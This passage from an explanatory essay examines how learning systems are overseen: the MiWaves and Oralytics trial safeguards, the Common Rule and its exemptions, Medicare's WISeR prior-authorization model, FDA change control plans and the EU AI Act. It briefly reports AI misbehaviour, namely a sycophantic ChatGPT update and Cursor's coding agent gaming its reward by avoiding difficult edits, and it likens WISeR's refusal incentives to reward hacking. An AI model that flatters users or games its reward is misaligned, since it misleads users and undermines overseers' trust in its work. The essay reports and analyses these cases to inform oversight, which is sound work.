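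After the second crash caused by a memory failure, the MiWaves team added more memory and a red alert to warn them before memory ran out. The alert went off once, and they added more.

The most serious loss of data does not appear among the alerts. According to Trella and colleagues' 2024 paper, an engineering fault caused the data of seven of the 79 Oralytics participants to be saved incorrectly, and the researchers could not use it. Losing nearly a tenth of a trial's data fits the definition of a red problem, and Oralytics had a red check for errors in saving data. Yet the 2026 paper reports no red problems in Oralytics. The monitoring system seems either to have missed the fault or to have failed to record it.

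### Whether participants benefited

There is some evidence that the Oralytics algorithm learned real effects of its messages. The 2024 paper examined 16 situations, each a combination of the time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and use of the app. For each one, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times as if messages had no effect in that situation, to see what the algorithm might appear to learn by chance. In some situations, the real algorithm's estimates were unlike those chance usually produced. It learned that a message helped in the evening when someone had been brushing badly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before, and that a message did not help in the morning when someone had been brushing almost ideally, had received several messages and had opened the app. A third pattern looked just as convincing on a graph but was probably due to chance.

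This does not show that people's teeth benefited. The researchers left the main analysis, of whether a message improves the next brushing, to a later paper. Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, gives only the protocol under the trial's publications. Even the main analysis can't show whether people brushed better than they would have without the app, because it will measure the effect of individual messages and everyone in the trial had the app.

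A larger trial should answer that question. It planned to enrol 230 people between January 2026 and September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. One group gets personalised coaching for 19 weeks, while the other gets ordinary instruction and standard feedback on their brushing. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial* describes an algorithm that adjusts the content of messages as well as their timing and frequency, so it can help or annoy people in more ways.

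Syfrah reports that the MiWaves pilot's two main outcomes were the share of participants who downloaded the app and the share who rated it positively. The pilot had no comparison group, so it could not establish whether the app reduced cannabis use.

### A reward that is wrong from the start

The two trials are good evidence that prepared fallbacks can keep a learning app running through crashes, lost data and broken connections, but not that the same safeguards would stop an algorithm from learning to do harm. Trella and colleagues deliberately limit yellow problems to technical failures, such as garbled data, and leave out faults in the learning itself, such as a poor starting point or a change in the people using the app.

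If engagement with MiWaves had led people to smoke more, the algorithm would have kept optimizing for engagement, and none of the published red checks would have detected the harm. The flattering version of ChatGPT would have passed the same checks, because its software worked as its engineers intended. Catching this kind of harm requires a separate measure of how people are doing and someone with the authority to stop the trial, such as an independent monitoring board.

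The fallbacks also rely on both options being safe. It is harmless to decide at random whether to send a toothbrushing reminder, but doing the same with a drug would require equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better for the patient.

### The cost for a product with millions of users

The engineering would take a large company little staff time. One researcher designed and built the MiWaves learning software, including its monitoring, in under four months. Two people built the Oralytics version in about a year. A company would also have to record the probability of every choice, the information used to make it and the version of the rules in use, which takes storage but no new technology.

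Adding more people would still cause problems. In Oralytics, a trial with fewer than 80 participants, one of the data failures occurred because the algorithm sent more requests as people joined, until the server stopped responding to them.

In a product with ten million users, MiWaves' weekly check would flag about 130,000 people by chance, even with 50–50 odds. That is too many for staff to investigate, but they could watch the total. A rise to 133,000 would be far too large to be chance, so a fault that affected many users slightly would be easier to detect than in a small trial, but a fault that badly affected 20 people would be almost impossible to find this way.

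The two trials needed to give each option at least a 20% chance of being chosen, partly because they had so little data. A large product could use a lower minimum. With ten million choices a day, a minimum of 1% would still produce 100,000 records of the less favoured option, and far fewer people would get it unnecessarily.

Companies would probably find the frozen protocol hardest to accept. Cursor changed its reward function after its coding agent learned to avoid difficult edits by asking questions. Under a frozen protocol, it would have had to either let the problem continue or stop the experiment, return to an earlier version and start again with a new design. The second option resembles the cycle of deployment and redesign that Gazi and colleagues describe. It would slow a company down but force somebody to examine what the system had learned before giving it a new goal.

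Keeping the last valid rules would suit a chatbot or coding agent well because it is much like a rollback. The 50–50 choice has no obvious equivalent for a language model, which doesn't choose between two prepared options that someone has already judged safe. Trella and colleagues acknowledge that language models will need additional monitoring.

Asking for consent would reduce the number of people a product could learn from, but a company with ten million users would still have 100,000 volunteers if only 1% agreed. The company could let the system learn from them and give everyone else a fixed version. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, so the company would need to test what the system had learned before releasing it more widely.

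## Laws on research and on systems that keep learning

An ethics board had to approve the trials of Oralytics and MiWaves, but Cursor needed no outside approval to give its customers a new coding agent every five hours. In the United States, the difference comes largely from the Common Rule, the federal regulation that requires ethics review and informed consent for much research on people.

### What the Common Rule leaves out

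The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. It covers research that participating federal agencies carry out or fund. A company that pays for its own experiments is usually outside the rule, however great the risk to its users.

But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, and a Maryland law applies the federal protections to all research on people in the state. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry asked Maryland's attorney general to enforce that law against Facebook over its altered news feeds.

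Extending the Common Rule to every company would not be enough, because the rule defines research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge. A company that tests two versions of its own product can say it is only trying to improve the product. That argument is weaker if the company publishes the results, so the law would give companies a reason to keep them secret.

It is hard to say how much harm the Common Rule prevents, because nobody counts the studies that researchers drop or soften when they expect an ethics board to object.

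### The exemption for public benefit programmes

The rule also exempts many experiments that the government runs. In the 1970s Georgia planned to make some patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, pay part of the cost of their care. The federal health department approved this as a demonstration project. Patients sued, and in *Crane v. Mathews* (1976) a federal court held that the department's research rules applied, so an ethics board had to consider whether the project put patients at risk. The case shows that the rules could delay an experiment on poor patients, but it is not evidence that the delay protected anyone's health.

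In 1983 the department exempted most such projects. It argued that officials already reviewed them, so an ethics board would only duplicate the work and slow it down. The current exemption covers federal projects that study or try to improve public benefit programmes, including how people obtain benefits and how the programmes pay for services. Agencies must list exempt projects on a public website before the projects begin, but the listing gives people no way to refuse.

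One argument for the exemption, discussed with the Nairobi disconnections, is that a government may sometimes test a policy without asking each person for consent. But the officials who review a project often work for the department that wants it to go ahead, whereas an ethics board includes members with no stake in the policy.

### WISeR's design

The exemption expressly covers projects that waive the usual rules under section 1115A of the Social Security Act. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) relied on that section for WISeR, a test of AI-assisted reviews in Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. The Common Rule therefore did not require CMS to get an ethics board's approval or patients' consent.

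CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) describes a programme in which private companies review certain treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington from January 2026 until the end of 2031. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose them because it believed doctors often provided them wastefully or fraudulently. EFF, a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that the programme could affect as many as 6.4 million people.

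A doctor may ask a company for approval before giving a treatment. Software can approve the request, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor who doesn't ask in advance faces a review before Medicare pays, so patients in the six states can't avoid the reviews by choosing a doctor who doesn't take part.

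CMS had some evidence that advance approval could work. After it began requiring approval for five outpatient services, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar requirement for regular ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. But Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the contractors that normally process Medicare's claims are paid for the cost of their reviews. WISeR's contractors instead earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so the earlier results can't show whether paying contractors this way is safe.

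### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a company refuses a treatment that would have cost Medicare $10,000. CMS reduces the saving by the share of such claims that Medicare used to refuse. If that share was 3%, the saving is $9,700. EFF says the companies receive up to 20% of the savings, so the company could earn $1,940 by refusing the treatment and nothing by approving it.

To discourage wrongful refusals, CMS audits decisions, lowers payments to companies with poor quality scores, and can remove a company from the programme. A company earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and wins approval, or treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal over the bill. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that companies bear the cost of reviewing resubmitted requests, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time.

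The financial penalty for poor quality is small, however. EFF obtained CMS records showing that low scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%, so the company in the example would still earn at least $1,746. The appeal process also offers little help to a patient who can't risk the cost, because an appeal can begin only after someone has provided the treatment, submitted a claim and been denied payment. If the patient gives up after a wrongful refusal, the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the mistake.

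This resembles reward hacking, even if nobody intends it. CMS wants to prevent unnecessary treatment, but the measure it bases payment on also rises when a patient abandons necessary treatment.

### Results so far

The first months brought delays and missing decision letters. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS had promised decisions within 72 hours. Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. It told Genzeon, the company in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. Genzeon later said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews.

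*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, includes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals. The survey found that treatments patients used to receive within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Both the senator and the hospitals had reasons to highlight problems, but CMS's own letters support the complaint about delays.

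It is less clear how many refusals were wrong. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix, the company in Washington, refused more than it approved. Some refusals may have prevented useless treatment, and others may have reflected missing paperwork. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved initially and 84% after a physician's review. The increase suggests that the physicians' review mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the remaining refusals were justified.

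Doctors told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited. These reports are evidence of suffering, but not of how common it was. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care, but CMS has not published enough to rule it out. In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office (2026) released a letter asking for each state's waiting times, refusals and appeals. In the letter, House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

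CMS plans an independent evaluation, but it chose the states partly for the number of treatments they provided and the ease of comparing them with other places, rather than by lottery. With six companies working in six states, it will also be hard to separate a company's performance from local conditions. A lottery among counties would have given clearer evidence and left some patients under the old system.

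CMS could also have started with a rehearsal like Amsterdam's, in which the companies reviewed requests without affecting anyone's treatment. Instead, it launched WISeR six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, warned that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. This fallback protects patients better than making them wait, but it loses the savings that CMS wanted.

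### Whether WISeR's models learn

No public evidence shows whether the companies' models update themselves from decisions. EFF's records left important questions about the AI unanswered. According to slides from a presentation by Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), Innovaccer "tuned AI" to find information in patients' charts. This means that staff adjusted the system, but the slides don't show that they trained it on approvals and refusals.

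Training on those decisions would be risky because a wrongful refusal may look the same in the records as a correct one if the patient gives up. A model that learned from such records would become more likely to refuse similar patients, and the company would earn money from each refusal.

WISeR's exemption for reliable doctors could also distort the data. Companies can exempt doctors from review if enough of their requests are approved. National Law Review reports that a company may not require an approval rate above 90%, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* sets the threshold at 80%. The exemption spares good doctors some paperwork, but a company that refuses more requests will exempt fewer doctors, and its model will receive few new cases from exempt doctors.

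### Who can stop WISeR

Section 1115A requires the health secretary to change or end a test unless the test is expected to either save money without reducing the quality of care or improve care without raising costs. This is a kind of stopping rule, but it sets no limit on wrongful refusals, and the secretary who applies it also leads the department running the test. The law also bars courts from reviewing most decisions about a test's design.

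Congress has more power. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. That conclusion weakens the argument that a legitimate authority's approval of the policy made patients' consent unnecessary. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal WISeR. A House committee had voted to cut off its funding, but Congress then kept it running with a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

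The safeguards have caught serious delays and forced some companies to correct them, though only after patients had waited. Most rules in this field have weaker evidence behind them. It is still unknown whether the audits prevented any wrongful refusals.

### Whether a learning device does research on its patients

The line between research and ordinary activity is also hard to draw for medical devices. Most AI devices are "locked", meaning they give the same answer whenever they receive the same data. An adaptive device keeps learning from patients after it goes on sale.

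Some bioethicists argue that using a medical device that keeps learning after its release counts as research on its patients. In medicine, treatment aims to help the patient being treated, while research aims to produce knowledge that can help others. They reason that training the first version on patients' records was research, and that the device continues the same process. A patient could usually get the same benefit from a locked copy, which no longer learns, so the learning mainly serves other people.

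The bioethicists also worry that the maker has a reason to encourage the product's use even when another test would suit the patient better, because every additional patient provides data that can improve it. Data from people with rare conditions may be especially valuable. If the learning is research, an ethics board should review it, and patients should normally give consent. The board could allow a simpler form of consent, or none, when the risk is low.

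A device that learns about one patient solely to treat that patient is an exception. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, adjusts its doses as it learns what its user needs. The bioethicists would probably count this as treatment, as long as the maker doesn't use the results to improve other people's pumps.

One reply is that good hospitals learn from all their patients, and that oversight should depend on the work's risk and burden rather than on whether someone calls it research. This seems right as a guide to how much review a device needs. A hospital shouldn't need a long consent form every time it counts infections. But basing oversight on risk and burden doesn't remove the conflict between a patient's interests and those of a maker that wants data.

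A related reply treats the learning as quality improvement, in which a hospital uses its own results to improve care. The bioethicists find this more plausible when a device learns only from one hospital's patients. It is less convincing when the maker combines data from many hospitals, because an update can then help most patients while harming some of those whose data contributed to it. Suppose a device is correct for 80% of patients, and an update raises this to 85% for a group of 900 people but lowers it to 70% for a group of 100. Overall accuracy rises to 83.5%, but the device is now less accurate for the smaller group, whose data helped to train it.

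The bioethicists argue that a device can still learn a false pattern after a regulator has approved the kinds of change it can make, although others may say that this approval leaves little risk. Even a real improvement can cause mistakes, because doctors who learned when to distrust the old version may distrust the new one in the wrong cases.

The argument is strongest for a device that explores, meaning that it sometimes recommends a different dose to learn what happens. Doing so changes a patient's treatment, and should require that patient's consent. If a device only records what happened after ordinary care, the main burdens are extra data collection and the effects of later updates.

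The bioethicists suggest letting some devices learn under the rules for research, then giving all other patients the tested version. This would slow improvement, but most patients would get a version that someone had checked.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has concentrated on the narrower problem of keeping a device safe when its software changes. Normally a manufacturer must apply again before making a significant change. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

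A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays:

| Part of the plan | What it must explain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | What the maker intends to change | Retrain the software to read images from new scanners |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version | Test it on 2,000 new images, and reject it if it finds fewer than 92% of collapsed lungs |
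| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer missed cases on new scanners, but a risk of more on old ones, so test both separately |

The plan can't give the maker general permission to improve the product. The maker would need to apply again if the software began looking for cancer as well, or if a new version failed the tests in the protocol and the maker still wanted to release it.

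The FDA's list of AI devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, but it did not mark which ones had a plan, so counting those that did means reading each device's summary. Only a small minority seem to have had one then, probably dozens.

The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include automatic updates, so a device could in principle retrain and update itself within approved limits. Some authorized devices, like the iLet, already adapt to the individual user. There appears to be no well-documented case of an authorized device that retrains itself on many patients and changes their care without anyone checking the new version.

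A good update plan would have helped with some of the failures in AI products. OpenAI, for example, would have had to state beforehand which behaviours an update to ChatGPT must not worsen, though this would have helped with sycophancy only if sycophancy was on the list. But the maker usually runs the tests itself, and the FDA doesn't review each new version. There is no good evidence yet that these plans have prevented harm. They also don't settle the bioethicists' question about consent, because a safe update can still come from research on patients who never agreed to take part.

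### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data those systems later learn from. The Act calls this a feedback loop. The high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, policing, border control and welfare decisions, as well as many medical devices.

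The duty fits the problem of selective labels that arose in Amsterdam. If a welfare model learned only from the people it flagged, its maker would have to address the feedback loop, perhaps by having experts review some unflagged applications on paper. The Act doesn't specify how much bias is too much or which remedy to use, so much will depend on technical standards and regulators.

Nobody has to comply with this duty yet. It was due to apply to uses such as hiring and welfare in August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. Amendments in 2026 postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay lets makers wait for standards, but it also means there can be no evidence yet that the duty has prevented harm.

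The Act also has an equivalent of the FDA's plans. A major change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, unless the maker described the change at the start and the initial assessment covered it.

### Testing AI on the public in Europe

The delay did not cover the Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which have applied since 2 August 2026. They let a company try a system on the public before putting it on the market, for uses such as hiring and welfare. The main conditions are these:

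- The company must send a plan to a national regulator. If the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval.
- The test may last six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more if it explains why.
- People must give informed consent beforehand. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.
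- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The company must report serious incidents, and must fix the problem at once or stop the test.

Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test and its results must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards.

Under these conditions, Amsterdam's pilot could not have screened every welfare application with an untested model for three months. The city would have had to ask applicants for consent first and have caseworkers screen those who refused. People with something to hide might have refused more often, which would have made the results less representative. But the city could have randomly assigned the volunteers to the model or a caseworker, giving it the comparison that its pilot lacked. The condition about reversing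 decisions would have been harder to meet, because officials can ignore a flag but can't undo a visit to someone's home.

The rules are four months old, so no one can know yet whether they prevent harm. They cover only temporary tests of high-risk systems before launch, so they would not have applied to Instacart's price tests, the flattering version of ChatGPT or Cursor's five-hour updates.

The Act also encourages "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. Linnet Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology that it is unclear what a sandbox could mean for generative AI, since companies are already building it into software that people can hardly avoid. Taylor wants regulators to widen their definition of an experiment to include tests that the subjects can't see. A rule that applies only before launch can't cover experiments that a product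 keeps running for as long as people use it.
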